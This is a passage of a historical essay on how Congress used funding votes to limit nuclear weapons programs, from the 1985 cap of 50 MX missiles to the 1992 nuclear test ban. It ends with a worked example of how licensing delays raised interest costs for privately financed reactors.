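In early 1983 Reagan appointed a Commission on Strategic Forces under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small single-warhead missile, nicknamed Midgetman. Many arms-control supporters thought single-warhead missiles would make both sides less nervous, because an enemy gains little by using one or more warheads to destroy just one. In effect the commission offered a trade in which the administration would get the MX, and moderate Democrats would get Midgetman and a promise of serious arms talks.

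This infuriated opponents. For years the Air Force had said it needed the MX because silos were vulnerable, and now the commission proposed to put the MX in those silos. Mawby called the report "a pretty bald-faced attempt to legitimize" the missile. Wertheimer disliked the logic of offering two new weapons to people who wanted none, and he expected the administration to take its 100 MX missiles and never build Midgetman.

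The trade nevertheless won over the members it was meant for. Mawby thought about 180 House members would oppose the MX under almost any circumstances. On May 24, 1983, the House voted to release the money that Congress had fenced the previous December, and only 186 members voted no, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983). The Senate passed its own resolution 59 to 39 the next day, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114* (1983). Opponents in the House had lost 59 votes in less than six months, even though the new House that took office in January had more Democrats.

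AuCoin warned his colleagues that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently canceled after passing this stage of funding, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984).

### The freeze vote and the money vote

The House had passed the nuclear freeze resolution (278 to 149) 20 days before it released the MX money. Wertheimer's group had seen the danger that this order would let members vote for the freeze, take credit at home for supporting arms control, and then vote for the missile.

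At least 82 House members must have voted for both the freeze and the MX, since the freeze got 278 votes and the missile 239 in a House with 435 seats. According to Mawby, the members who backed both measures deliberately arranged the order of the votes. The best known were two Democrats, Les Aspin of Wisconsin and Norman Dicks of Washington, who led the fights for both the freeze and the MX. Mawby remembered Aspin arguing that the quarrel over the missile would never end until somebody built it, and said Dicks felt he had to support some weapon after voting for the freeze.

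The two votes were formally consistent. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), the freeze resolution stated that nothing in it should prevent the modernization and deployment of American weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and it disclaimed any kind of unilateral disarmament. Voting for the freeze therefore did not commit a member to any position on the MX.

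Local activists who had spent two years collecting signatures were horrified, and some called the members traitors. Mawby said that the anger faded, but that supporters remembered the lesson and worked harder on the funding votes afterward. The freeze itself went no further in Congress. In October 1984 Edward Kennedy tried to attach a freeze to a bill raising the federal debt limit, but the Senate set his amendment aside by 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* (1984).

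### Narrow losses, 1983 and 1984

On July 20, 1983, the House voted on whether to fund production of the first missiles for actual use. The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) reported that $2.6 billion for 27 missiles was at stake. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248* (1983) shows that 207 members voted to strike the production money, 21 more than had opposed the missile in May.

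Anger over the freeze may explain some of that rise, but the two votes were also on different questions. The May vote was on testing the missile and developing a way to base it, and the July vote was on buying it. A cautious member could vote yes in May and no in July without anyone having changed his mind.

In November, Addabbo's attempt to remove the money from the appropriation failed by nine votes, and Congress paid for the first 21 missiles. Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 215* (1983) and *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 327* (1983) show that opponents lost by wider margins in the Senate, by 15 votes in July and 19 in November.

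Mawby and some of his colleagues then asked their allies in Congress to cancel the 21 missiles. The allies "looked at us like we were crazy," he said. They told him that Congress didn't work that way and that the campaign couldn't promise them the votes. The campaigners began to consider limiting the number of missiles instead. Mawby dated this to a House vote of 218 to 213 in early 1984, but he seems to have merged two votes. The House approved money for the first 21 missiles in November 1983, and the closest match in 1984 is a vote of 212 to 218 on May 16.

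In the May vote, Mavroules had asked the House to stop buying missiles for a year. His amendment described this as a moratorium, not a unilateral end to the program, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 631* (1984). It still fell six votes short. Southern members helped defeat it, and Southern Changes reported that the South had backed the missile more strongly than any other region.

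The House nevertheless passed a defense bill that allowed 15 missiles but barred the Air Force from spending anything on them until Congress voted again the following spring. Wertheimer may have been describing this episode when he recalled one of the most incredible fights he had ever seen. He said the House voted three times in one day, with margins of three, two and one, and that one member ran into the chamber after time had expired with the vote tied. He gave no date, but he described it as a win after a long run of defeats, which fits the spring of 1984 better than any day in 1985.

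In June 1984 the missile nearly lost in the Senate too. Reagan had asked for 40 missiles that year, but the Armed Services Committee had cut the number to 21. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, proposed an amendment to delete those 21 and move some of the money to conventional forces. The Senate voted 55 to 41 to set it aside, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 502* (1984).

Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, then offered a milder proposal to put the MX on hold for a year while the Pentagon studied a small single-warhead missile. UPI (1984) reported that Reagan lobbied against it all afternoon. The Senate split 48 to 48, and Vice President George Bush broke the tie in the missile's favor. Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, who had been on the losing side, told reporters, "We won." He correctly predicted that the Air Force would never deploy 100 MX missiles in Minuteman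 silos.

The two chambers eventually agreed on a fence. The president could have money for 21 more missiles if he sent Congress a report after March 1, 1985, and each chamber then approved the spending twice. This time Congress used joint resolutions, which avoided the constitutional doubt about the 1982 fence.

### Reagan wins in March 1985

The fence gave opponents four chances to stop the money, but it also let Reagan time the debate to coincide with the opening of new arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. His administration told senators in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (Reagan, 1985) that ending the program would mean "a significant reduction in our chances" of an agreement. The missile had become a bargaining chip, so members could vote for it without thinking it was any good. Gary Hart, the Colorado Democrat who led the Senate opposition, said that many of his colleagues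 had voted yes while "holding their nose" (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Frees MX Funds, 55 to 45*).

A few members decided the House votes. The day before the first vote, Speaker Thomas P. O'Neill, who opposed the missile, counted 195 Democrats and 21 Republicans on his side. Those 216 members were half of the 432 who voted the next day, and a tie would have blocked release of the money. But the administration had flown its chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, a Democrat, back from Geneva to talk to wavering members. When the House voted, O'Neill had 24 Republicans but only 189 Democrats, the Los Angeles Times reported, and he lost by six votes. He blamed Kampelman's trip for the loss of about half a dozen Democrats, which matches the drop from his earlier count.

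O'Neill also suspected more ordinary inducements. He pointed out that the president's staff had a say in where billions of dollars of federal grants went. Bill Alexander, a Democratic leader from Arkansas, said some members believed Republicans had promised to go easier on them at the next election, but neither he nor O'Neill offered proof.

Two days later the House approved the money for the last time, but opponents said support for the missile had peaked. The Los Angeles Times expected moderates such as Aspin and Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, to stop backing Reagan at the next vote. Many senators had voted yes to avoid embarrassing the negotiators and planned to phase the missile out afterward.

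### The cap

In May 1985 Nunn, the Democrat whom other senators followed on defense, proposed limiting deployment to 40 missiles and building only 12 in the coming year, down from the 48 the administration had first requested. Reagan offered a "pause" at 50. His staff insisted on that word instead of "halt," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Offers MX 'Pause' at 50 in Compromise Plan* (1985). On the same day the Senate rejected Hart's amendment to end production altogether, with only 42 senators in favor, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 85* (1985).

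Two days later Nunn accepted a ceiling of 50 missiles. He gave up the lower number to avoid the risk of getting no ceiling at all, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *The MX Vs. Readiness* (1985). The Senate passed the compromise 78 to 20, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 93* (1985). It allowed more than 50 missiles only if the administration found a better way to base them. The Pentagon also had to accept 12 new missiles for the year. Time's *Half Full* noted that Reagan had won funding for the MX only two months earlier.

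Some supporters of the missile were worn out. During the debate, Chic Hecht, a Republican from Nevada, complained in roughly these words about "the folly of having to address the MX year after year" (Hecht 1985, *Congressional Record*, Volume 131, Number 69, May 23, 1985).

In June the House voted 233 to 184 for language favoring a limit of 40 missiles. Mawby remembered this as a permanent cap, but Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 152* (1985) describes it as a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion. By Mawby's account, the Senate's version would have lasted one year. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on a permanent limit of 50, combining the Senate's number with the House's preference for permanence.

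The campaigners had worked hard to win the Senate because they thought a win in the House alone would be worthless. The House could refuse a year's funding by itself, but it couldn't impose a permanent limit without the Senate.

The fight over that year's money continued into the autumn. On October 30 Barney Frank persuaded the House to delete $1.7 billion for the 12 missiles, but the administration got the vote reversed within hours. Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 342* (1985) gives the final count as 210 to 214. The Los Angeles Times named three members who switched sides and three others who had voted with Frank but missed the second vote. If all six had voted with him again, he would have won by 216 to 211.

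### Why Congress stopped at 50

Mawby and Wertheimer both credited the public, but their word isn't conclusive because they had organized the public's part in the fight. The votes partly support them. Opposition in the House rose from 82 votes in 1980 to more than 200 in July 1983, then stayed between 207 and 213 for the next two years. Republicans gained seats in the 1984 election, so the opponents kept level only by winning over more Democrats. They still fell a few votes short nearly every time.

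An Air Force officer agreed that voters had made the difference. He told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?*, that constituents were pressing members of Congress who normally supported the Pentagon. But he thought those constituents were worried about the federal deficit, not nuclear war.

The deficit gave the missile's opponents a useful argument. In March 1985 government auditors put the cost of deploying 100 missiles at $26.3 billion, of which the Air Force had already spent $12.5 billion. In October Frank told members that they could vote to cut $1.7 billion and nobody would accuse them of harming national security. But the deficit doesn't explain why Congress singled out the MX, because it was also buying other expensive weapons. Tight budgets forced a choice among weapons, and some members ranked the MX last. One senator who wanted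 to phase the missile out told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that he preferred to spend the money on the Stealth bomber and an advanced cruise missile, which he rated "much, much more important."

The MX came last largely because nobody had found a good place to put it. Dense pack did damage in 1982, but the administration had abandoned that plan by the following spring, so the wider basing problem explains the cap adopted in 1985 better than dense pack alone does. Aspin joked in late 1984 that the Pentagon had considered 34 ways to base the missile, including disguised beer trucks, and the Senate's compromise tied any missiles beyond the fiftieth to a new basing plan. R. James Woolsey, who had served on the Scowcroft Commission, told the Los Angeles Times that the cheapest plan likely to survive an attack was probably still to shuttle the missiles among shelters, as Carter had proposed.

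Ranchers and the Mormon Church had helped to defeat that plan. Their opposition protected two states, and it also left the administration with a missile that had to go into vulnerable silos. Four years later, that vulnerability gave senators who did not object to nuclear weapons a military reason to vote against expanding the force.

The Scowcroft Commission helped the missile's supporters. Without its bargain, Congress might well have cancelled the MX in the spring of 1983, when it was still withholding the money and dense pack was a recent embarrassment. Reagan still credited the commission's "bipartisan consensus" after the final House vote of March 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). The bargain helps explain why Congress bought any missiles, but it doesn't explain the cap of 50, because the commission had asked for 100. Aspin and Dicks, who had defended the bargain, eventually accepted the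 cap. Mawby thought they feared getting no missiles and wanted the argument to end.

Of these causes, the basing problem seems the most important, because it gave moderates such as Nunn a reason to stop that had nothing to do with disarmament. Members who doubted the missile would have found it easier to approve another batch each year than to fight a popular president. The coalition made them vote on it repeatedly while people at home paid attention, and by 1985 a limit looked attractive even to some who had supported the missile. The roll calls can't show how many votes the protesters changed, but with margins of six and seven, they didn't need to change many to make the White House bargain.

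The Air Force deployed 50 MX missiles. Reagan had wanted 100 and Carter 200, while the coalition's groups had wanted none. Each MX carried ten warheads and replaced a Minuteman with three, so the 50 missiles added 350 warheads to an American arsenal of 10,000 to 11,000. The cap prevented the addition of another 350 under Reagan's plan. Richard Betts, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, called an addition of that size "pretty trivial." By that standard, the cap also looks modest as a disarmament measure.

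The limit Congress put on the MX was unusual. Mawby claimed that no sitting president had ever before been denied a major weapon he wanted, but that is an overstatement, since Reagan got half of his missiles. The Los Angeles Times more cautiously called the Senate vote one of the "extremely rare occasions" when Congress had sharply cut back a major weapons program already under way. AuCoin's 1983 warning still held, because Congress had not canceled the MX. In December 1987 the administration still wanted the other 50 missiles, and Wertheimer said that Common Cause would fight any attempt to add even one.

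## Other funding fights: nuclear tests, space weapons and the programs that survived

The MX missile was an unusually good target for a funding fight because nobody had found a safe place to put it. Other weapons were much harder to stop. On May 16, 1984, 212 House members voted to suspend MX purchases for a year and lost by six votes. The next day Theodore Weiss, a New York Democrat, asked the House to strike the money for Trident II, a new and more accurate submarine missile. He lost 93 to 319, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 634* (1984). At least 119 members who had voted against the MX did not vote against Trident II.

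On both days those members belonged to the same parties, represented the same districts and had heard from the same protesters, so only the weapon was different. A missile submarine is very hard to find at sea, so the best argument against the MX didn't apply to Trident II. No ranchers had to live next to it, either. Arms-control groups objected that Trident II would be accurate enough for a first strike on Soviet silos, but this worried moderate members much less. The Navy deployed the missile in 1990 and still uses it.

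### Weapons that Congress kept buying

The Pershing II, a missile the Army planned to station in West Germany, survived by an even wider margin. On July 20, 1982, Ronald Dellums, whose 1980 attempt against the MX had also lost heavily, asked the House to delete $549.6 million for the missile and lost 74 to 311, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 544* (1982). He also proposed cutting $51 billion from the defense bill, including much of the money for the MX, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Only 55 members supported that, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 539* (1982).

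Sixteen days later, the same House rejected the nuclear freeze resolution by two votes, with 202 members in favor, according to Santese (2023), in *The SDI*. At least 128 of those 202 had not voted to delete the Pershing II, although a freeze would have kept it out of Germany. The freeze would have bound both superpowers, while Dellums wanted the United States to give up a missile that its European allies had agreed to accept and that its negotiators were using in talks with Moscow. In May 1984 Mike Lowry, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed delaying the money until the following April. He lost 122 to 294, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 645* (1984). The United States scrapped its Pershing IIs under a treaty that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987.

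Church and peace groups had fought the B-1 bomber for years when President Carter canceled production in June 1977. But Carter let the Air Force keep flying the prototypes as a research project, so Reagan had a tested design ready when he decided in 1981 to buy 100 B-1s, and Congress paid for all of them. Carter's decision had made no production the default, but the campaigners' victory could last only until a president and a Congress both wanted the plane.

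Congress capped the MX but funded most of the rest of the nuclear buildup, including cruise missiles and new warheads. The money it approved for strategic nuclear forces more than doubled in dollar terms between 1980 and 1985, when the freeze movement was at its largest.

### From a resolution to a cut-off

The House passed the freeze resolution in May 1983, but the arms race continued. At the end of that year, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, the movement's national organization, decided to ask Congress for a binding measure that would cut off money for testing and deploying new weapons as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from both.

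Testing turned out to be the most promising part of this plan. Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, writes that activists saw a test ban as a concrete step toward the freeze. He ran SANE for most of the 1980s, so he is describing his own campaign. Testing was a good target because weapon designers relied on test explosions and seismic instruments could detect most of them from far away. Members of Congress could therefore vote to stop American tests on the condition that the Soviet Union stopped too, which protected them from the charge of unilateral disarmament.

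Gorbachev made this much easier in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. According to Cortright, SANE and the Freeze Campaign then collected more than a million signatures in three months for a joint halt. In 1986 a new group, American Peace Test, began organizing civil disobedience at the Nevada test site, and thousands of people traveled there.

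Both chambers passed nonbinding resolutions that year urging Reagan to reopen negotiations on a test ban, and he ignored them. On August 8, 1986, the House voted 234 to 155 for a nine-month ban on tests above one kiloton, a small fraction of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban would apply only if the Soviet Union conducted no tests and both countries accepted monitoring, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1986 Scorecard Vote* (1986). One of the amendment's sponsors was Les Aspin, who had led the fight for the MX three years earlier.

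The Republican Senate did not agree, and House Democrats dropped the ban that October as Reagan left to meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Few wanted to seem to undermine a president on his way to arms talks. The same reluctance had helped Reagan save the MX in March 1985. The House passed similar cut-offs in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate refused them too, even though Democrats now controlled it.

### Satellites and missile defense

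Congress had more success with limits on space weapons. The Air Force was developing a small missile that a fighter jet could launch at a satellite, and in 1984 the House voted to stop tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The two chambers settled on weaker terms. According to Voteview's summary of that year's defense bill, the president had to certify that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons, and the Air Force could conduct no more than two tests in the fiscal year.

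In September 1985 the Air Force destroyed an old American satellite in one of these tests. Congress responded that December by banning further tests against objects in space, again on the condition that the Soviet Union refrained. The Air Force gave up on the weapon in 1988 because it couldn't rely on a system it wasn't allowed to test fully.

The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, was much larger. Reagan announced it in March 1983 as a research program for a shield against Soviet missiles. Anti-nuclear activists hated the idea, but according to Santese, the leaders of the Freeze Campaign found it hard to mobilize people against a research project, which seemed less real than a missile, and that year they printed fact sheets about it but held no public events. Reagan had also presented the shield as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which was awkward for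 a movement with the same aim.

The effective limits on Star Wars came from inside Congress, sometimes from supporters of the program. In 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to require new congressional approval before the administration could conduct tests that went beyond the accepted reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The amendment's chief author, Sam Nunn, was one of the Senate's strongest supporters of spending on the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes 58-38 to Limit ‘Star Wars’ Tests*. When Republicans complained that he was intruding on the president's authority over treaties, Nunn answered that "it is a power-of-the-purse question." That December Reagan signed a compromise that temporarily kept the tests within the accepted reading of the treaty.

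Congress also cut the program's budget requests. For fiscal 1988 Reagan asked for $5.7 billion, while the Senate's bill provided $4.5 billion and the House's $3.1 billion. Five years later the program received $3.8 billion, about $1.5 billion less than the administration had requested, according to a table in Physics Today's *In Its Rush to the Elections, Congress Skimps on Research* (1992). That was still slightly more than its 1987 budget of $3.55 billion, so Congress had slowed the program's growth but had not come close to ending it.

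### The test ban of 1992

By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia and France had stopped testing nuclear weapons, but President George H. W. Bush's administration had not. It argued that it needed at least six tests a year to keep the American arsenal safe and working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*. George Mitchell, the Senate's Democratic leader, angrily pointed out that the administration had conducted a test within days of signing an arms reduction agreement with Boris Yeltsin in June (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

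On June 4 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year moratorium on nuclear tests, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992). Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat who had joined the protests in Nevada, sponsored the moratorium and attached it to the year's defense authorization. The House then also put a moratorium into the energy and water appropriation, the bill that paid for the tests.

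The leading Senate sponsor was Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican. As a Navy officer he had visited Hiroshima a month after the bombing, and in 1982 he had introduced the freeze resolution with Edward Kennedy. He also co-managed the energy and water bill, so he knew its contents well. He wrote the amendment with Mitchell and James Exon, a moderate Nebraska Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces.

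The two chambers considered several versions, which differed in how long testing would stop and what would happen next.

| Version | Immediate halt | Tests allowed afterward | Permanent end |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | One year, unless the former Soviet Union tested | No limit | None |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | No tests except for safety, with the president's certification | The same exception | None |
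| Hatfield's amendment as he offered it | Until July 1, 1993 | Up to 15, mainly for safety | After September 30, 1996 |
| The law | Nine months | Up to 15, mainly for safety | After September 30, 1996, unless a foreign state tests |

J. Bennett Johnston, the Louisiana Democrat who managed the bill with Hatfield, opposed the amendment. According to the Congressional Record of August 3, 1992, he argued that most American warheads lacked modern safety features and that designers needed nuclear tests to add them. He put into the record a government list of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons, many of them bomber crashes.

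Hatfield's amendment partly answered him. After the halt, the Energy Department could test warheads that had received a new safety feature, such as an explosive less likely to go off in a fire, with a limit of five tests in each reporting period and 15 in all. The president first had to send Congress a yearly report on the planned tests, which Congress would have 90 days to disapprove. In each period, he could replace one safety test with a reliability test if he certified that the reliability test was vital to national security, and he could give another to Britain, which tested its warheads in Nevada. Senators who would have opposed an immediate ban could accept this schedule, and on August 3 the Senate passed the amendment by 68 to 26.

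The wording also made the result last. A funding rider usually expires with the year's bill, but Hatfield's began with the word "Hereafter" and covered money from any law "for any other fiscal year." The clause that ended testing in 1996 didn't mention money, so Congress was enacting a ban inside a spending bill. Opponents of testing needed to win only once, because after 1996 supporters would need a new law or a foreign test to resume testing.

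### Why Bush signed it

Bush had threatened a veto, but the same bill contained $517 million for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, which he needed to win in November. The House had already voted 231 to 182 in June to end the collider. In September the House accepted the Senate's testing provision by 224 to 151, and the Senate gave final approval by voice vote. A senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times that the collider made a veto "politically untenable" (*Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*).

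This was probably less cunning than Cortright and Physics Today suggest. Cortright calls it clever drafting by the sponsors, and Physics Today describes it as a ploy in which some of the collider's opponents took part. The sponsors did choose to fight on the energy and water bill, but Johnston told the Senate that it contained the testing money every year. It also normally paid for accelerators, because the Energy Department ran both programs. The House had put the two together before the Senate voted, and a White House policy statement of June 16 had already objected to both the moratorium and the cut in the collider's money.

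The Senate vote of August 3 was large enough to override a veto, but the House vote was not, although Cortright also writes that Bush faced a veto-proof majority. With 375 House members voting, an override needed 250 votes, and supporters had 224. Some absent members might have helped, and others might have switched sides, but Bush had a fair chance of sustaining a veto if he had been willing to risk losing the collider.

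Bush signed the bill on October 2, in front of guests from the collider laboratory. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he welcomed the accelerator money, called the testing section "highly objectionable" and promised to seek new legislation. A month later he lost the election to Bill Clinton, who favored the ban.

The collider survived only one more year. The House voted overwhelmingly to end it, and in October 1993 Clinton reluctantly signed the bill that did. The project was about one-fifth complete, and the $640 million in that year's bill went toward dismantling it, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). The House wanted to save money and faced no mass movement against particle physics. The collider still depended on a new appropriation every year, but the test ban, which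 Congress had passed in the same bill as the collider's 1992 money, no longer did.

Kopetski gave most of the credit for the ban to events abroad, telling the Los Angeles Times, "It's the collapse of the Soviet Union that has really forced the deciding votes." Judging by the tallies, he seems to have been right about the Senate but not the House. In 1986, when the Soviet Union was still a dangerous rival, 234 House members voted to suspend tests, and 237 did in June 1992. The movement and its allies had built a House majority years before the Cold War ended, but it achieved nothing until the Senate agreed.

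### What the government bought instead of tests

The amendment allowed up to 15 more tests, and in the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all 15, with six for each of the two design laboratories and three for Britain. O'Leary, a former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons, astonished her staff by saying she needed to learn more first.

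Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed testing, attended the meeting she called. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019), he explains that the law set strict conditions, which the proposals didn't seem to meet. The only new safety feature proposed was a less sensitive explosive for the Navy's missile warheads, and the Navy had already refused it because it might make the warheads heavier. The laboratories had no specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon. Von Hippel remembers one laboratory director then saying, in effect, that they could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as they had received for testing.

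O'Leary recommended no tests. The secretaries of defense and state opposed her, but Clinton sided with her and extended the moratorium in July 1993. His staff set a floor of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons program, and the laboratories used their share to study explosions with computers and lasers. One laser facility cost $3.5 billion. Congress also set aside $211.3 million in fiscal 1994 to maintain the Nevada site and keep it able to resume tests, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2531*. By 2019, von Hippel writes, the department's weapons spending was well above Cold War levels, although the operational stockpile had shrunk by about 80%. He adds that it would be unfair to blame the whole increase on the replacement for testing.

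So the ban ended the explosions but left the budget intact. This was a poor result for anyone who wanted to reduce spending on nuclear weapons, but probably a good compromise for opponents of testing, because the laboratories might have spent years trying to reverse the ban if their budget had been cut.

In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but in 1999 the Senate refused to ratify it. U.S. law also bans tests, but the text now in force, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, lifts the ban if a foreign state tests after September 30, 1996. On a plain reading, the ban ended when India tested in 1998. Pakistan tested later that year, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

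The United States has nevertheless conducted no explosive test since 1992, after 1,054 by its own count, according to the Congressional Research Service. In autumn 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests, but his energy secretary then said the government was planning no nuclear explosions "at this time." Cortright estimates that preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more. A president would probably need money from Congress for that work, so opponents may get another funding vote even without the ban.

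### The bunker buster

In the 2000s, Congress used the energy and water bill against another nuclear project, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, commonly called the bunker buster. George W. Bush's administration wanted to study whether engineers could strengthen an existing nuclear bomb so that it would burrow into rock and destroy a buried command post. Critics pointed out that the bomb would still throw up a lot of radioactive debris, and they feared that such a specific purpose would make it more tempting to use.

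The administration asked for $27.6 million for fiscal 2005. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on energy and water spending, took the money out, and Congress approved none. The administration asked for a smaller sum the next year. In October 2005 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, a Republican who had supported the study, announced that the administration had dropped the request.

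Arms-control groups had lobbied against the bomb without a movement as large as the freeze behind them, and perhaps they didn't need one. The project was still on paper and employed few people, and its funding request was less than half the price of one MX missile. One determined subcommittee chairman from the president's own party could block the funding largely alone.

### Money that Congress couldn't see

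These campaigners all knew which programs to oppose, but during the Second World War the public and nearly all of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. President Roosevelt started the work with money he could spend at his discretion. The War Department later hid much larger sums in broad accounts such as "Expediting Production."

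In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders that the money was for an atomic bomb, and they arranged for the House to approve it without debate. A few senior senators learned of the project that June. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the project's plants in 1943, but Stimson persuaded him not to investigate them.

Congress voted for the money throughout, which technically satisfied the Constitution's rule about appropriations, but almost none of its members knew what they were funding, and no constituent could write to them about it. Protesters can use public funding as leverage only if the public knows about the program.

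Secrecy also protected later weapons. The Air Force kept the cost of the B-2 Stealth bomber classified for most of the 1980s, while Congress fought year after year over the MX. Members began to debate the bomber's cost openly around 1989, when it turned out to be more than $500 million per plane. By 1992 the administration had cut its plans from 132 bombers to 20. The end of the Cold War explains much of that cut, so secrecy was not the plane's only protection.

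### Did protest move votes?

Political scientists have studied why members of Congress voted as they did on nuclear weapons. In *Congressional Voting on the Nuclear Freeze Resolutions* (1985), James McCormick compared House members' votes on the freeze in 1982 and 1983 with their ideology, party and constituencies, and found that ideology predicted the votes best. In *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990), James Lindsay tested whether members support weapons because the contracts bring money to their constituencies. He analyzed roll calls on strategic weapons and found that ideology predicted members' votes much better than the local economic stake did.

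These results suggest that protest had less influence than campaigners claim, but they don't show that it had none. Researchers often measure ideology with ratings that interest groups calculate from members' votes, which can include the vote being studied. The League of Conservation Voters, for instance, counted the 1986 vote on nuclear tests in its scorecard. A deeper problem is that a statistical study will attribute a liberal member's votes against the MX to his ideology, even if freeze volunteers helped to elect him in November 1982.

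Larry Bartels measured what the public wanted more directly. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (1991), he sorted survey answers about defense spending from the 1980 election campaign by congressional district and compared them with House votes on the defense budget in 1981. He estimated that public demand for more spending added almost $17 billion to the Pentagon's appropriation, about a tenth of the total. So constituents can move funding votes, even on defense, though in 1981 they moved them toward more weapons. But Bartels measured opinion rather than protest, and most people with an opinion never go to a march.

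In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf used statistical tests and case studies to examine the movement's effect on presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan. He concluded that protest had made them more willing to seek arms talks, through elections, alliances with critics in Congress, and officials who took up the activists' ideas. This is good evidence that protest can matter, but Knopf studied its effect on negotiation, not funding.

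Henry Maar reaches a similar conclusion about Reagan in *Freeze!* (2022), a history based largely on the archives of the movement and the administration. Santese, who used the same kinds of archives, found that the White House set up a group in the spring of 1982 to counter the freeze. It worried, among other things, that public pressure would lead Congress to go beyond resolutions and cut the weapons budget. This suggests that Reagan's advisers took the movement seriously, whether or not it changed votes in Congress.

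David Meyer is more skeptical in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), his political history of the freeze. He argues that the movement grew when Reagan's policies drove moderate arms-control experts into opposition, and that politicians then adopted a milder version of its proposal that threatened very little. His account fits the 1983 freeze resolution, which cut nothing, but it fits the test ban less well. Activists and their allies in Congress turned that vague demand into a binding law, although it took them almost a decade.

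None of these studies can fully separate the effect of protest from those of party, ideology and cost, because the four usually changed together. Democrats gained House seats in 1982 while the movement was growing, the deficit was widening and Reagan was frightening people with talk of limited nuclear war. The two votes of May 1984 are closer to an experiment, because almost nothing but the weapon changed overnight. Protest can't explain why 119 more members opposed the MX than Trident II, but it may well explain why opposition to the MX had grown so much since 1980.

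## Protest against reactors, contractors and crops financed by private money

Congress never voted on money to build the Seabrook nuclear power plant in New Hampshire. Opponents of the Clinch River reactor could ask the House to delete its funding in 1982 because the federal government was paying for most of that project. Seabrook belonged to a group of electric utilities, and private shareholders owned the largest of them. Shareholder-owned utilities were also building most of the country's other large reactors. They sold shares and bonds to pay for construction and expected to recover the money through customers' bills.

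Opponents of these reactors therefore looked for other decisions they could influence. The federal government had to license each plant, and state commissions had to approve what the utilities charged for electricity.

### How delay adds to the cost of a reactor

In the 1970s and 1980s, a utility needed a federal permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. At each stage, people who lived nearby could intervene, or join the case as parties, which let them demand documents, question the utility's engineers under oath, and appeal. The licensing boards rarely refused a license, but a contested case could take years, during which a utility that had borrowed to build a plant was paying interest.

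Suppose a utility spends $200 million at the end of each year for five years and borrows all of it at 10%. The plant is then complete, but opponents delay its operating license for three more years. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| End of year | Spent on construction | Interest so far | Total debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| 3 | 600 | 62 | 662 |
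| 4 | 800 | 128 | 928 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 221 | 1,221 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 343 | 1,343 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 477 | 1,477 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 625 | 1,625 |

The debt grows by $404 million during the three years when the utility builds nothing. In general, a debt of *D* at interest rate *r* grows to *D*(1 + *r*)ⁿ after *n* years of delay.

Delay costs the most at the end of a project, when interest accrues on the most debt. The same three-year stoppage just after the utility had borrowed its first $200 million would have added only about $97 million to the final debt. Opponents who held up an operating license could therefore do about four times as much financial damage as those who interrupted the early work.

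### Who pays for an unfinished plant

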